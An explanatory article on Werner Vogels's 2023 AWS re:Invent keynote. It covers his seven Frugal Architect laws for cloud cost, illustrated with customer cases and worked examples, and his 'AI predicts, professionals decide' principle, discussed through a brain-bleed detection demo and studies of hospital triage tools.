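# Werner Vogels's 2023 AWS re:Invent keynote: the Frugal Architect and the use of AI

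## The keynote, its setting and what it covered

On 30 November 2023 Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, gave the closing keynote of AWS re:Invent, the annual Las Vegas conference of Amazon's computing business. He spoke for nearly two hours. He spent roughly the first hour explaining how to design computer systems whose running costs and energy use stay in proportion to what the business earns, and presented this advice as seven "laws" called The Frugal Architect. He then turned to artificial intelligence (AI) and argued that software should make predictions while people make the decisions.

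Vogels is a Dutch computer scientist who worked at Cornell University before joining Amazon. By November 2024 he had been at the company for twenty years, as he wrote in *Return of The Frugal Architect(s)* (2024), a post on his blog All Things Distributed. He still held the same job in November 2026, when Amazon (2026) published his technology predictions for the coming year.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells cloud computing. Its customers rent processing power, storage and databases over the internet instead of buying servers. They pay for what they use and can add or drop capacity in minutes, so a developer can raise a company's bill with a few lines of code, long before the finance department notices. Vogels told the audience that "every engineering decision is a buying decision", as quoted in Forrester's *AWS’s Silent Nod To FinOps* (2023).

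AWS held the first re:Invent in 2012, and 6,000 people attended, according to InfoQ's *Architecture, Strategy at Center of First AWS Conference* (2012). The 2023 conference was the twelfth, and Vogels's talk was the last of its five keynotes.

### Why cost was on customers' minds

Money had become tight in the technology industry. Interest rates had risen, and LeadDev (2023), a publication for engineering managers, described companies asking their engineers to find savings, especially in cloud infrastructure, after a long run of very fast growth had ended. Two weeks after the keynote, LeadDev cited a count by the tracking site Layoffs.fyi showing that more than 1,000 technology companies had laid off 260,000 people that year.

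Cloud bills were still growing. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CTO Werner Vogels architects a more frugal future* (2023) cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that customers would spend $678 billion on the cloud in 2024, up about 20% from $563 billion in 2023. Gartner attributed the rise partly to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Its best-known form, the large language model, learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write prose and programs. Training and running such models takes a great deal of computing. ITPro's live report from the conference, *AWS re:Invent 2023* (2023), noted that the cost of training had climbed rapidly over the previous year or so.

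Companies had begun to manage cloud spending through FinOps, a practice in which engineers, finance staff and managers share responsibility for it. The FinOps Foundation, which promotes the practice, already had over 12,000 members, and AWS had joined by late October. Forrester thought the main cloud question of 2023 was how to get the most value out of the spending, and took the keynote as an endorsement of FinOps, although Vogels never used the word. In late 2026, Amazon reported, Vogels said that cost control had been a main concern of chief information officers for the last few years, and that geopolitical tensions had become their first question only in the past year.

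A cloud provider earns money from its customers' waste, at least in the short run, so it may seem odd for one to teach them to spend less. Constellation Research's *Amazon's Vogels says 'cost awareness is a lost art'* suggested that AWS was playing to its strength as a low-cost provider while businesses were trimming their cloud bills and dropping vendors. That seems plausible, since customers who were going to cut their spending anyway might stay with AWS if Amazon's advice and tools helped them do it.

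### The "art of architecting for cost"

Vogels opened by recalling that before the cloud, engineers worked with a fixed number of machines. They often could not build the system they wanted, so they found clever ways to fit the work into their hardware. The cloud removed that limit, and speed became the priority. He said that people freed from a constraint tend to go to the opposite extreme, and that in the process "we kind of lost this art of architecting for cost", as LeadDev quoted him. He proposed that companies set their own limits on cost and environmental impact. Pluralsight's *AWS re:Invent 2023* (2023) adds that such limits should bring back some of the old inventiveness.

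On a company's own servers, a wasteful program eventually runs out of capacity, and somebody has to fix it. In the cloud, the same program gets more machines and keeps running, and the only sign of trouble is a larger bill, which may reach a different department weeks later. Because the technology doesn't force a fix, the company has to decide to make one.

Vogels extended the argument to the environment. Customers pay for each resource they use, so he called cost a "close proxy" for sustainability and asked the audience to think of both whenever he said "cost". His two early examples were the American public broadcaster PBS, which had cut its streaming costs by 80% after rebuilding its systems in the cloud, and the Dutch file-transfer company WeTransfer, which had cut emissions from its servers by 78% in 2022.

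### The 2012 version

Vogels had made all of these points before. In October 2008, when many companies were again watching their spending closely, he argued in *Using the Cloud to build highly-efficient systems* (2008), also on All Things Distributed, that renting infrastructure turns a capital expense into a variable cost and so makes the link between spending and revenue clearer. He put the idea in the form he still used in 2023 at the first re:Invent, on 29 November 2012. InfoQ reported that the keynote centred on an architecture with cost built into the design, and that Vogels used the same wording as in a recent blog post. He said a company's costs should grow along the same dimension as its revenue, which for Amazon.com was the number of orders. The 2012 post also contains the advice he repeated on stage in 2023, to find the dimension you will make money over and then "make sure that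 the architecture follows the money".

For example, a shop might pay $10,000 a month for computing and take 100,000 orders, or 10 cents an order. If orders double and the bill rises to $16,000, each order costs 8 cents, so the higher bill is good news. If the bill rises to $16,000 but orders stay the same, the shop is paying for something that brings in no money.

One of Vogels's examples in 2012 fits the rule well, though he used it mainly to recommend splitting systems into independent parts. IMDb, the film database that Amazon owns, was so tightly connected to Amazon's shop that it had to add capacity whenever the shop got busier. This meant that IMDb's costs depended on the shop's customers rather than its own. Engineers then placed AWS's storage service, S3, between the two so that each could grow at its own pace.

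Another case came from Ryan Park of the image-sharing site Pinterest. The blogger aarondelp (2012), in *AWS re:Invent Werner Vogel Keynote Live Blog*, recorded from his talk that Pinterest had cut its running cost from $54 to $20 an hour. It did so partly by shutting down about 20% of its capacity outside busy hours, and partly by buying reserved capacity for steady traffic and cheaper spot capacity (spare machines at a variable price) for some of the rest. The notes don't break down the saving between the two methods. The breakdown matters for Vogels's later claim about sustainability because cost is a fair proxy for resources only when a customer saves money by using less. Switching a machine off also saves energy, but getting the same machine at a discount does not.

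The 2012 talk also suggests that the story of a lost art is a little too simple. In it, Vogels presented the end of hardware limits as pure gain and told architects to avoid putting constraints on a system up front. According to aarondelp's notes, he cited figures that 31% of projects built around fixed resources were never completed and 52% went over budget. He also said that Amazon itself had been stuck with idle capacity, because it had to own enough servers for peaks such as Black Friday. So limited hardware did not reliably make engineers thrifty. They probably did lose the habit of making a program small and efficient because there was no alternative. That is a real loss, but it gives no reason to think that systems were cheaper overall before the cloud.

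### The talk in order

AWS lists these timings on its video page:

| Starts at | Part of the talk |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Welcome |
| 4:00 | The Frugal Architect: why cost belongs in design |
| 16:00 | First law: treat cost as a non-functional requirement |
| 20:00 | Second law: keep costs in line with what the business earns |
| 32:15 | Guest: Cat Swetel of Nubank, a Brazilian bank |
| 41:00 | Fourth law: without measurement, nobody knows what a system costs |
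| 48:45 | Two launches of monitoring tools |
| 1:21:00 | Guest: Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit |
| 1:30:30 | Demonstration: machine learning in radiology |
| 1:46:20 | Three launches of tools for developers |

Vogels grouped the seven laws under design, measurement and optimisation. Swetel's account of how Nubank stabilised its systems and costs relates to the third law, on trade-offs. Between the three parts, Vogels returned to a filmed parody of *The Matrix*, in which characters called the Architect and the Predictor promote grand, centralised designs.

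The first law treats cost as a non-functional requirement. In software engineering, a functional requirement is something a system must do, such as take a payment, while a non-functional requirement is a standard for how well it must run. *The Laws of Frugal Architecture*, a page on The Frugal Architect, the website Vogels launched with the talk, gives availability, security and accessibility as examples. Engineers agree on such standards before they build and check them afterwards. Vogels wanted them to do the same with cost, which many teams only look at once the bill arrives.

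After the laws, Vogels gave a short history of AI, from Alan Turing through the rule-based "expert systems" of later decades to today's models, and then showed organisations that use machine learning. A machine-learning program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Once trained on many scans with and without bleeding, for example, it can estimate whether a new scan shows any. The radiology demonstration used a program of this kind. The last part of the keynote covered software development, including AWS's assistants Amazon Q and CodeWhisperer.

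AWS marks five product launches in the talk. Pluralsight describes them as follows:

- **myApplications**, in the AWS Management Console (the web page from which customers run their accounts), shows the cost, health, security and performance of each application.
- **Amazon CloudWatch Application Signals** gathers an application's main performance figures, such as the volume of requests and the delay in answering them, on one dashboard.
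- **Amazon SageMaker Studio Code Editor** adds an editor based on Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software, to AWS's service for building machine-learning models.
- **AWS Application Composer in VS Code** lets developers put together the cloud services they need as a diagram, inside Visual Studio Code.
- **Amazon Inspector's container scanning** looks for security flaws in packaged software while a company's automated tools are building and releasing it.

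Application Signals was released only as a preview, while Constellation Research listed myApplications as generally available. As described, only myApplications displays costs, which is a bit surprising for a talk about money. Constellation's analyst Holger Mueller recalled that Vogels's keynotes used to include half of the conference's announcements, and said that Vogels had since moved to teaching good practice.

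### Older AI, and a book that does not exist

Vogels did not mention AI until the second hour of his keynote, as Caylent's *Werner Vogels Keynote Recap* notes, and then he talked mostly about what he called "good, old-fashioned AI" rather than generative AI. Generative AI was more prominent elsewhere at the conference. Amazon (2023) had listed "Generative AI everywhere" first among the things to expect that week, and Adam Selipsky, then the head of AWS, used his keynote on 28 November to announce Amazon Q, additions to Bedrock (AWS's service for using large language models) and a new chip for training them.

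He used the phrase to mean machine learning that classifies, scores or forecasts. Researchers usually use it for the rule-based programs that came before machine learning, so his usage can be confusing. His examples were a rice institute in the Philippines that picks out good seeds, drones that recognise single weeds in a field, a company that looks for signs of brain injury in newborns, and Thorn's search for images of child abuse. None of these tasks requires a program that writes. He said that "not everything" needs a large language model and that small, fast and inexpensive models are often enough. He did not dismiss generative AI, which led the list of predictions he published the same morning and came up again in the closing part of the keynote, on coding.

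*The Frugal Architect* is also easy to mistake for a full-length book, because Vogels kept referring to it on stage as if it were one and its website shows a book cover. Caylent's recap says he wrote a book. The reviewer at Cloud Academy (2023) searched for it on Amazon during the talk without success, and learned at the end that it was a short e-book with the same points as the keynote. The laws are free to read on the website, and each is only a few paragraphs long. Vogels relaunched the site in November 2024 with longer articles by other architects and a podcast, starting with Dan Conti, the former chief technology officer of WeTransfer.

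## Applying the seven laws of frugal architecture

The website explains each law only briefly, so most of the practical detail comes from the cases that Vogels and AWS's customers have described.

### Design

The first law is "Cost is a non-functional requirement". In practice, the team and the business agree on a cost target before any invoice arrives, such as 10 cents of computing per order. If the design exceeds the target, the team has to find a cheaper design, drop a feature, or persuade the business to pay more.

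The FinOps Foundation cites a rough estimate that design determines 70% of a physical product's lifetime cost. The share is probably lower for a cloud system, because software is easier to change after launch than a car, but changing it still takes engineers' time.

Cost stops being a "close proxy" for sustainability when a bill falls because of lower prices, as Pinterest's partly did. PBS's 80% cut in streaming costs is self-reported, with no control to show what would have happened otherwise. Mike Norton (2024), who runs cloud technology at PBS, later reported that its compute costs had fallen by 86% in a year when its compute usage doubled. An emissions estimate based on that bill would also have fallen by about 86%. Some of the saving came from no longer paying for idle servers, which probably saved energy, but the amount can't be calculated from the bill.

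WeTransfer's 78% cut in server emissions is also a customer's result without a control, and it is weak evidence that cost is a good proxy for emissions. AWS's account of the project gives no cost figure, and WeTransfer tracked its emissions with AWS's carbon-reporting tool instead of inferring them from its bill. AWS credits automatic scaling, which adds and removes servers as demand changes, while WeTransfer also mentions a switch to more efficient processors. The same server also causes more emissions on a grid that burns coal than on one that runs on hydropower, and its price may not reflect the difference. Cost is a good way to find idle machines, but a company should measure its emissions if it wants to make claims about them.

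The second law, "Systems that last align cost to business", restates the 2012 advice to follow the money. The number to track is the unit cost, which is the running cost divided by the number of orders or whatever else brings in revenue. Nubank divides by customers, and *Breaking Free from Vendor Lock-In* (Valadares and Rocha, 2026) puts its cost per active customer at $0.80.

In an invented example, a food-delivery app earns $0.40 per order. At 100,000 orders a month, its cloud bill is $30,000, or $0.30 an order, which leaves $10,000. Orders then grow to 150,000 and the bill doubles to $60,000. Each order now costs $0.40, so the profit is zero. That average understates the problem, because the extra 50,000 orders added $30,000 to the bill, or $0.60 each, so the app loses $0.20 on each of them. A unit cost that rises with volume is the clearest sign that a company has broken this law. The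 company then has to change the system, change the price, or stop pursuing growth.

The third law is "Architecting is a series of trade-offs". Vogels's example was AWS Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand without requiring them to manage servers. When AWS launched Lambda in 2014, it didn't know how people would use it. AWS put security first and gave each customer dedicated virtual machines (software imitations of computers, several of which can share one physical server), according to AWS's *Firecracker* (2018). This isolated customers from one another but made it hard to use each server's full capacity. Vogels described the choice as technical debt, a shortcut that the team knew it would have to fix later.

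AWS resolved it with Firecracker, a program that runs very small virtual machines and was designed specifically for services like Lambda (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, *Firecracker*, 2020). According to Adrian Colyer's summary of the paper (2020), a Lambda function may need only 128 megabytes of memory. Running it in a virtual machine with QEMU, a common general-purpose program, takes another 131 megabytes, which more than doubles the total. Firecracker adds only about 3. AWS could also promise customers up to ten times the capacity a server had, because few functions use their full allowance at once.

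The new design has its own weakness, as Firecracker managed about 13,000 disk operations a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. Customers had also asked for faster scaling and lower latency (delay), according to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), so cost wasn't the only motive for the change. Still, the case is a good model for the third law because AWS accepted inefficiency in exchange for safety while demand was uncertain, then replaced the design once it knew people wanted the service. A trade-off has gone wrong when nobody remembers making it, or when a temporary shortcut has no review date.

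### Nubank's rebuild

Vogels's guest from Nubank, Cat Swetel, described a harder case. In 2020 Brazil's central bank gave banks six months to build connections to Pix, its new system for instant transfers. Swetel (2024) recalled in *Cost Versus Stability in a Cloud Environment* that Pix payments outnumbered debit and credit card payments combined within a year of launch. A single app handled all of Nubank's Pix payments and also carried its other products. Nubank first responded by buying more and bigger machines. It was also preparing to go public in 2021, so it needed its systems to be both stable and cheap.

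Splitting services into smaller parts that could grow separately didn't go far enough. Engineers then made two changes that looked wasteful at first:

- They added fast solid-state disks to the machines that read from Nubank's main database, so that more data sat close at hand. For one service that tracks outgoing Pix transfers, each extra dollar spent on disks avoided $3,500 of scaling costs across the whole chain of services behind a payment.
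- They changed the garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs. The old one sometimes froze a service while the others waited for it. The new one uses more processor time but pauses only briefly.

Amazon's summary of the keynote reports better stability, more predictable workloads and a 92% decrease in latency. It doesn't specify which operation became faster or over what period, and there was no control here either. Swetel's longer account from a year later explains how the changes worked but doesn't repeat the 92% figure.

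Amazon's summary also says that Nubank's "9 million customers" saved $8 billion in fees in 2022. The $8 billion matches Nubank's own announcement (2023), but the customer count does not, since Nubank had 75 million customers by January 2023 and more than 80 million by May. Divided among 80 million customers, the saving is about $100 each, which is far more believable than the almost $900 each that 9 million would imply. The fees that customers saved also don't measure what the rebuild saved.

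Swetel concluded that cost and stability are often not a real trade-off, which conflicts slightly with the third law. I think both can be right. The service that got the disks did face a trade-off, since its bill went up. The trade-off disappeared only when Nubank counted the cost of the whole payment. So before accepting a trade-off, a team should check whether it is counting the cost of one component or of everything that depends on it.

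### Measure

The fourth law is "Unobserved systems lead to unknown costs". Pluralsight reported that Vogels recommended measuring cost for each small service and for the system as a whole, alongside the conversion rate (the share of visitors who buy). Engineers can then see what a change costs and whether it brings in sales. Collecting and storing this data also costs money, so a company has to decide how much to spend on measurement. It is measuring too little if the bill jumps and nobody can tell which service is responsible.

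Vogels showed that measurement changes behaviour with a story about old houses in Amsterdam, where homes with the electricity meter in the hallway used less power than those with it in the basement. The story is usually credited to the systems researcher Donella Meadows. In the version in Pearce's *The Simplest Way to Improve Performance* (2016), the houses were nearly identical and stood in a suburb near Amsterdam, and those with the meter in the hall used a third less electricity. Meadows herself introduced a version with "the story goes", as quoted in *Donella Meadows’ Leverage Points*, so it is best treated as an anecdote.

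Better studies find a much smaller effect in the same direction. The Behavioural Insights Team, a London research group, combined seven studies of British smart meters, which usually come with an in-home display, and estimated that the meters cut electricity use by 3.43% (Jones, 2023, *Smart meters deliver larger savings than expected in GB*). This was more than the 3.0% the UK government had expected, but only about a tenth of the effect in the story. The studies were quasi-experimental (DESNZ, 2026, *Smart metering roll-out*), meaning they compared households without assigning meters at random.

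Earlier reviews had found average savings of 6% to 7% from feedback and similar measures. Buckley (2018), in *Incentivising households to reduce their electricity consumption*, found that newer studies, with larger samples and better controls, generally show smaller effects. Khanna, Danilenko and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral, information and monetary interventions to reduce energy consumption in households*, likewise report a small to moderate average effect across all such measures. The design of the feedback seems to matter, because in a Dutch field experiment listed by OECD OPSI (2024), a continuous display in the home worked best.

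None of these studies tested engineers, so the effect on them could be smaller or larger. A household pays its own electricity bill, while an engineer spends the employer's money and may ignore the cost figures. But one engineer can remove more waste in an afternoon than a family could in years. To motivate teams, Nubank named a "cost champion" in each established business unit and charged most cloud costs to the unit that caused them. It made an exception for the tools that test and release software, because Swetel didn't want teams to save money by releasing less often.

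Many companies don't have the data. Mark Robinson, an infrastructure engineer at the financial technology company Plaid, told LeadDev after the keynote that "most engineers lack signal" about efficiency, because real-time cost data is hard to get. He has a point, since a small company may not be able to afford to build its own dashboards, as PBS did, or buy specialist software, as Nubank did. But it can divide yesterday's bill by yesterday's orders. This will usually show that there is a problem weeks before the finance department asks about it, though not what caused it.

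The fifth law is "Cost-aware architectures implement cost controls". Once a company can see a cost, it needs a way to reduce it without taking the whole system down. The Frugal Architect sorts components into three tiers:

- **Tier 1** is essential, and the company keeps it running regardless of cost.
- **Tier 2** is important, but the company can scale it down for a while.
- **Tier 3** is nice to have, and should be cheap and easy to control.

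Controls include switching features off, limiting how often people can use them, keeping fewer logs and showing less detail on a page. Vogels wanted engineers to "build the switch" and the business to decide when to use it, because the business has to answer for what customers lose.

Suppose the invented delivery app has a tier 3 feature, such as a live map of every courier, that costs $18,000 a month. Switching it off would lose the app 5% of its orders.

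| | Orders | Revenue | Cloud bill | Cost per order | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | 100,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $0.30 | $10,000 |
| After growth | 150,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0.40 | $0 |
| Feature switched off | 142,500 | $57,000 | $42,000 | $0.29 | $15,000 |

The company gives up $3,000 of revenue to save $18,000. It would come out ahead as long as it lost fewer than 45,000 orders, or 30%. This calculation leaves out annoyed customers who order less in later months, so the company should run the test for longer than a few days before it decides.

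It also depends on putting the feature in the right tier, which is hard to judge by intuition. Justyn Green (2023), of the consultancy Versent, recounts Vogels's story about customer reviews on Amazon.com. When the reviews stopped loading, purchases fell sharply because shoppers relied on other people's opinions, even though reviews seem optional for taking an order. If the map in the example mattered as much and 35% of orders disappeared, the app would earn $39,000 against a bill of $42,000. Before assigning a tier, companies should therefore switch the feature off for a small share of users and count the orders. Without such switches, a company in a cost crisis can only pay the bill or shut something down in a hurry.

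AWS sets the prices, so a customer could follow every law and still see its unit cost rise, or get a discount and mistake it for good engineering. A system designed closely around AWS's price list may also be harder to move to a competitor. These are fair objections to using cost as the only measure. Customers can detect price changes by tracking physical usage per order, such as machine-hours and gigabytes, alongside dollars per order, since a rise in dollars without a rise in usage means the price has changed.

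Forrester reported that AWS had joined the group behind FOCUS, a common FinOps format for billing data, which should make it easier to compare providers. Mainly large customers can use that comparison to bargain, but small ones still control how much they buy.

### Optimise

The sixth law, "Cost optimization is incremental", means repeatedly revisiting running systems, a phase the website labels "observe". For each resource, engineers ask whether they can stop it, move it, reduce it, or "rightsize" it by choosing a machine that fits the work. They also use profilers, tools that show which parts of a program take the most time. Green mentions a customer who blamed a whole application for its problems until someone fixed the business logic with three extra lines of code.

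PBS had a similar experience during the premiere of Ken Burns's documentary *The Vietnam War*. Norton writes that his team kept adding servers even though processor, memory and network use looked normal. Arbitrary limits, including one on how many files a server could have open, were holding the servers back. After removing them, PBS handled more traffic with fewer machines. It later switched to a more efficient video format and saved enough to restore the sharper picture it had given up on one platform to save money.

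It is hard to know when to stop cutting costs, because an engineer who trims costs isn't building anything new. Spending a week to save $50 a month wastes the engineer's time. A large company, though, can keep finding savings for a long time. *How Nubank saved $15M on Amazon DynamoDB costs with PointFive*, by Hazoom, McCauley and colleagues, describes how Nubank found over $15 million of savings on one database service while growing from 99 million to 119 million customers. PointFive sells the tool that Nubank used and its co-founder helped write the article, so it is partly an advertisement. Even so, Nubank still had a lot left to cut after Vogels had held it up as an example of frugality. Teams neglect the sixth law when the bill rises while traffic stays flat and nobody is responsible for finding out why.

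The seventh law is "Unchallenged success leads to assumptions". Vogels's example was the phrase "We're a Java shop", which he said he had heard too often from teams that choose a programming language out of habit. A team can apply the law by occasionally picking an old decision and looking for evidence against it. It then has to weigh the possible gain from a change against the money and effort needed to switch and the value of tools that everybody already knows. If nobody can say when the team last compared its language or database with an alternative, the team is probably relying on an assumption.

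According to Cloud Academy, Vogels even said that people should be coding in Rust, a language known for speed and for preventing many memory errors. The reviewer agreed that Rust would lower running costs but objected that Vogels had left out development, long-term maintenance and time to market. Python and Java developers are easy to find, and a senior Python developer starts again as a junior in Rust. The reviewer's case for Rust's speed also rested on how long Java and Python take to start, which matters a lot for a program that runs for a tenth of a second but very little for one that runs for weeks.

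Whether a rewrite pays for itself depends mainly on the size of the computing bill. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rewrite costs $300,000 in engineers' time and cuts computing costs by 40%. A company that spends $20,000 a month on computing saves $8,000 a month and needs more than three years to recover the cost. A company that spends $200,000 a month recovers it in less than four months. A faster program also saves little energy if the company keeps the same machines running.

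AWS's own example, Firecracker, is weak support for using Rust to save money. AWS cited safety as its reason for using Rust when it announced Firecracker, and much of the efficiency came from leaving out devices that Lambda doesn't need. Nubank made its savings while staying with Clojure, which runs on the Java platform. Rust makes sense for heavily used infrastructure and for code where a memory error would be dangerous, but recommending it as a general way to save money goes too far. Most teams should profile their existing program before replacing it.

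### How AWS has used the laws since

AWS has since worked the laws into its standard advice to customers. *Achieving Frugal Architecture* matches each law to the Well-Architected Framework, AWS's guidance on designing cloud systems. On the third law, AWS adds that customers generally shouldn't trade security for the framework's other goals, an approach it had also taken with Lambda. InfoQ's *How AWS Well-Architected Framework Supports Frugal Architecture* notes that the first, second, fifth and sixth laws largely repeat the framework's existing advice on cost. The framework has no section dedicated to the seventh law.

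The podcast on the relaunched website continued into 2025, with episodes on the wildfire-tracking app Watch Duty and the streaming business of Warner Bros. Discovery. These episodes are a good source of ideas, but AWS picks the guests and is unlikely to invite a company that followed the laws and saved nothing.

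## Using AI for predictions and leaving decisions to people

Vogels summed up his main advice on AI as "AI makes predictions, professionals decide", a phrase quoted by both SiliconANGLE and Pluralsight. Cloud Academy's recap uses a shorter version, "AI predicts, humans decide", as a heading. The original is a little stricter, since a professional has training and is accountable for the result, while "humans" could include anyone.

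Vogels made the same point at World Summit AI: "They make predictions for you. You still make the decisions." The transcript, CEO Interviews' *AI for Now* (2026), is dated 13 March 2026, which is almost certainly wrong. He probably gave the talk in October 2023, seven weeks before the keynote. In it, he greets an Amsterdam audience and jokes that everybody thinks AI started about six months ago. Digital Watch's *World Summit AI 2023* places that year's summit in Amsterdam on 11 and 12 October, and Qwoted's *World Summit AI 2024* lists him among the 2023 speakers.

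The talk contains a clear example of the principle. Amazon has billions of past orders and knows which were fraudulent, so it can train a model to give each new order a fraud score. Vogels said that a high-scoring order should go to a person to investigate rather than be cancelled automatically. Nobody investigates orders below the cut-off, though, so whoever sets it has already decided to let them through.

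### Choosing a problem and a model

Vogels's advice implies four steps: choose a problem that people already have, get good data on it, check whether a small, cheap model is good enough, and decide who acts on the output.

The International Rice Research Institute, near Manila, is a good example of the first step. It keeps about 200,000 kinds of rice in cold storage. Staff used to inspect incoming seeds by eye, and the institute lost many seeds to the backlog before they reached the freezer. A camera and an image-recognition model now pick out the bad ones, which Vogels said had raised productivity by 30% to 40%. The problem existed before anyone proposed AI, and each mistake affects only one seed.

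Mistakes do far more harm at Cergenx, the Irish company that looks for brain injury in newborns. (ITPro described its product as a hearing test, probably in error, since Amazon calls it a neurotechnology company.) The method may be as simple as the one for rice, but the company needs much stronger evidence before anyone relies on the results.

The hard step for Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, is handling the training data. Its classifier has to learn from hundreds of thousands of images, both abusive and harmless. Caylent notes that storing the abusive ones is normally illegal, so they have to stay on specially permitted systems outside the cloud. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn said its tools had reviewed more than 88 million files in 2022, and that a person might need three years to find a single abuse image among so many. People still check the files the software flags, though they can't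 check all the others, and Thorn blurs the pictures to make the work less distressing.

A small model can produce the label or score that each of these tasks needs, and its lower cost matters a lot at Thorn's scale. Checking 88 million files would cost $880,000 at a hypothetical price of one cent per file, but only $8,800 at a hundredth of a cent. A large general-purpose model can still be the better choice for a prototype, because it may need no training data, or for messy inputs such as doctors' letters. A team can start with the small model, test both on its own cases, and pay for the larger one only if the extra accuracy is worth the money.

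### The brain-scan demonstration

To show that such systems are easy to build, Vogels made one himself. According to The Echo's *Keynote address in Las Vegas mentions Tallaght University Hospital* (2023), he visited the Dublin hospital in September 2023 and met Professor Catherine Wall and Dr Dan Ryan. A stroke specialist there impressed on him that every second counts. Vogels then built a model over five Friday afternoons to detect bleeding in the brain on CT scans, which are X-ray images of the head in slices. The system works as follows:

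1. The hospital uploads a scan to AWS's store for medical images.
2. The model estimates whether the scan shows a bleed.
3. If it does, the software texts the neurologist and moves the scan up the radiologist's worklist.
4. The neurologist looks at the image and decides whether to drive to the hospital, and the radiologist reads the scan.

Professionals decide the treatment, but only at the fourth step. By then the software has woken one doctor and changed the order in which the other sees patients. If the model misses a bleed, nobody gets a text, and that patient may wait longer than before because flagged scans have moved ahead.

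Amazon has published the code, which Porter (2023) identifies in *It's a Great Time to Be a Builder* as the system from the keynote. Cloud Academy reports that Vogels wrote the first version in Python and then handed it over. The published project credits three other people, who used labelled scans from a public Radiological Society of North America competition and merged the different types of bleeding into one class, so the model only classifies scans as "normal" or "hemorrhage".

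A CT image contains more shades of grey than a screen can show, so radiologists view it at several brightness settings. The code imitates this by making three versions of each image, tuned to show the brain, the area around it and bone. It combines them as the red, green and blue channels of one picture, which an ordinary image model can process. The team took an existing image model, added a new final layer and trained it on the scans. The code also draws a heat map of the areas that influenced the result. This helps a doctor see where to look, though a bright patch doesn't prove there is a bleed.

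The Echo quoted Vogels as saying, "It is not that hard to build these models", which is fair for a prototype. But the published model classifies individual slices, while a hospital needs an assessment of the whole scan. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of healthy slices and each scan had 30 slices, 79% of healthy scans would contain at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent. Neighbouring slices look alike, so the real figure would be lower, but a hospital can't calculate it from the accuracy on single slices. The project's description gives no accuracy figures.

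Building a commercial product takes much more work. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) describes a tool that the Israeli company Aidoc developed on about 50,000 CT studies from nine sites and 17 scanner models.

### How many false alarms to accept

The Dublin neurologist told Vogels that he would rather wake at 3 a.m. for a false alarm than sleep through a real bleed. He might change his mind after a month if false alarms were frequent.

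Two measures describe a test like this. Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds it flags, and specificity is the share of scans without a bleed that it correctly leaves alone. The table uses invented figures of 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity for 1,000 scans:

| | 100 scans with bleeds | 20 scans with bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Bleeds missed | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49 |
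| Share of alarms that are real | 67% | 27% |

The model is equally good in both columns, but when bleeds are rare, the neurologist gets almost three false alarms for every real one. A hospital should ask how common bleeds are among its own patients before it relies on a supplier's accuracy figures. In Ginat's study, the Aidoc tool had 88.4% sensitivity and 96.1% specificity, close to the invented figures. In that study, 86% of the tool's flags were right, partly because about a fifth of the scans showed a bleed.

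The hospital can also change how readily the system sends alerts. Let *p* be the probability of a bleed, *B* the cost of missing one and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of *pB*, and sending an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. An alert is worthwhile when *pB* is larger, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If the hospital considers a missed bleed 49 times as bad as a false alarm, it should send an alert whenever the model's estimated probability of a bleed exceeds 1/50, or 2%. This only works if the model's estimates are accurate. If bleeds were more common in the training data than they are at the hospital, the estimates will probably be too high until someone corrects them.

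*B* is also easy to overestimate. A radiologist will still read the scan without an alert, so *B* is only the extra harm from finding the bleed later in the normal queue. If that happens within 15 minutes, an alert gains little. *C* may rise with the number of alarms, because a doctor may start to ignore the phone after ten bad nights. People have to make these judgements before the first scan arrives, so choosing the threshold may be the most important human decision in the system.

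### Results from hospitals

Several hospitals have tested similar tools, mostly using them to alert radiologists or reorder their lists. Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018), in *Advanced machine learning in action*, trained a model on 37,074 head scans from the American health system Geisinger. For three months they used it to change scans from "routine" to urgent, and *Machine Learning Applications in the Neuro ICU* summarises the effect on time to diagnosis. Ginat compared flagged and unflagged scans from 8,723 patients at one American academic hospital.

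Two other groups compared periods with and without a tool. *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists’ workflow* (2025) covers 956 scans at a hospital in Seoul, over 35 days before the software arrived and 35 days after. Cody Savage and colleagues studied 9,954 examinations with the Aidoc tool, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*

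| Study and patients | Measure | Without a flag or tool | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbabshirani and colleagues, routine scans | Median time to diagnosis | 512 min | 19 min |
| Ginat, outpatients | Median wait before a radiologist opened the scan | 326 min | 35 min |
| Ginat, inpatients | Same | 298 min | 298 min |
| Ginat, emergency patients | Same | 16 min | 14 min |
| Savage and colleagues, scans with bleeds | Mean time to report | 147.1 min | 149.9 min |
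| Seoul hospital, scans with bleeds | Median place in the day's reading order | 7.25 | 1.5 |

The most likely explanation for the spread is the length of the queue. Moving a scan to the front helps a lot if it would otherwise have waited until the evening, but very little if a radiologist was about to open it. Ginat thought emergency work was already too fast to speed up much. The gain in emergency work was largest around midday and between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m., especially at weekends, which fits with the Dublin neurologist wanting a text at night.

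The large time savings are less certain than they look. Ginat's study included only 39 flagged outpatients, and doctors may have asked for some of those scans to be read quickly because the patients seemed ill. In Seoul, average reporting times also fell sharply for scans without a bleed. Reordering the scans can't explain that, so something else probably changed too.

Savage and colleagues found no benefit in accuracy either. The radiologists alone did better than the AI alone, and when they used the tool, their specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%. This means they wrongly reported a bleed in about 7 of every 1,000 clear scans instead of 2.

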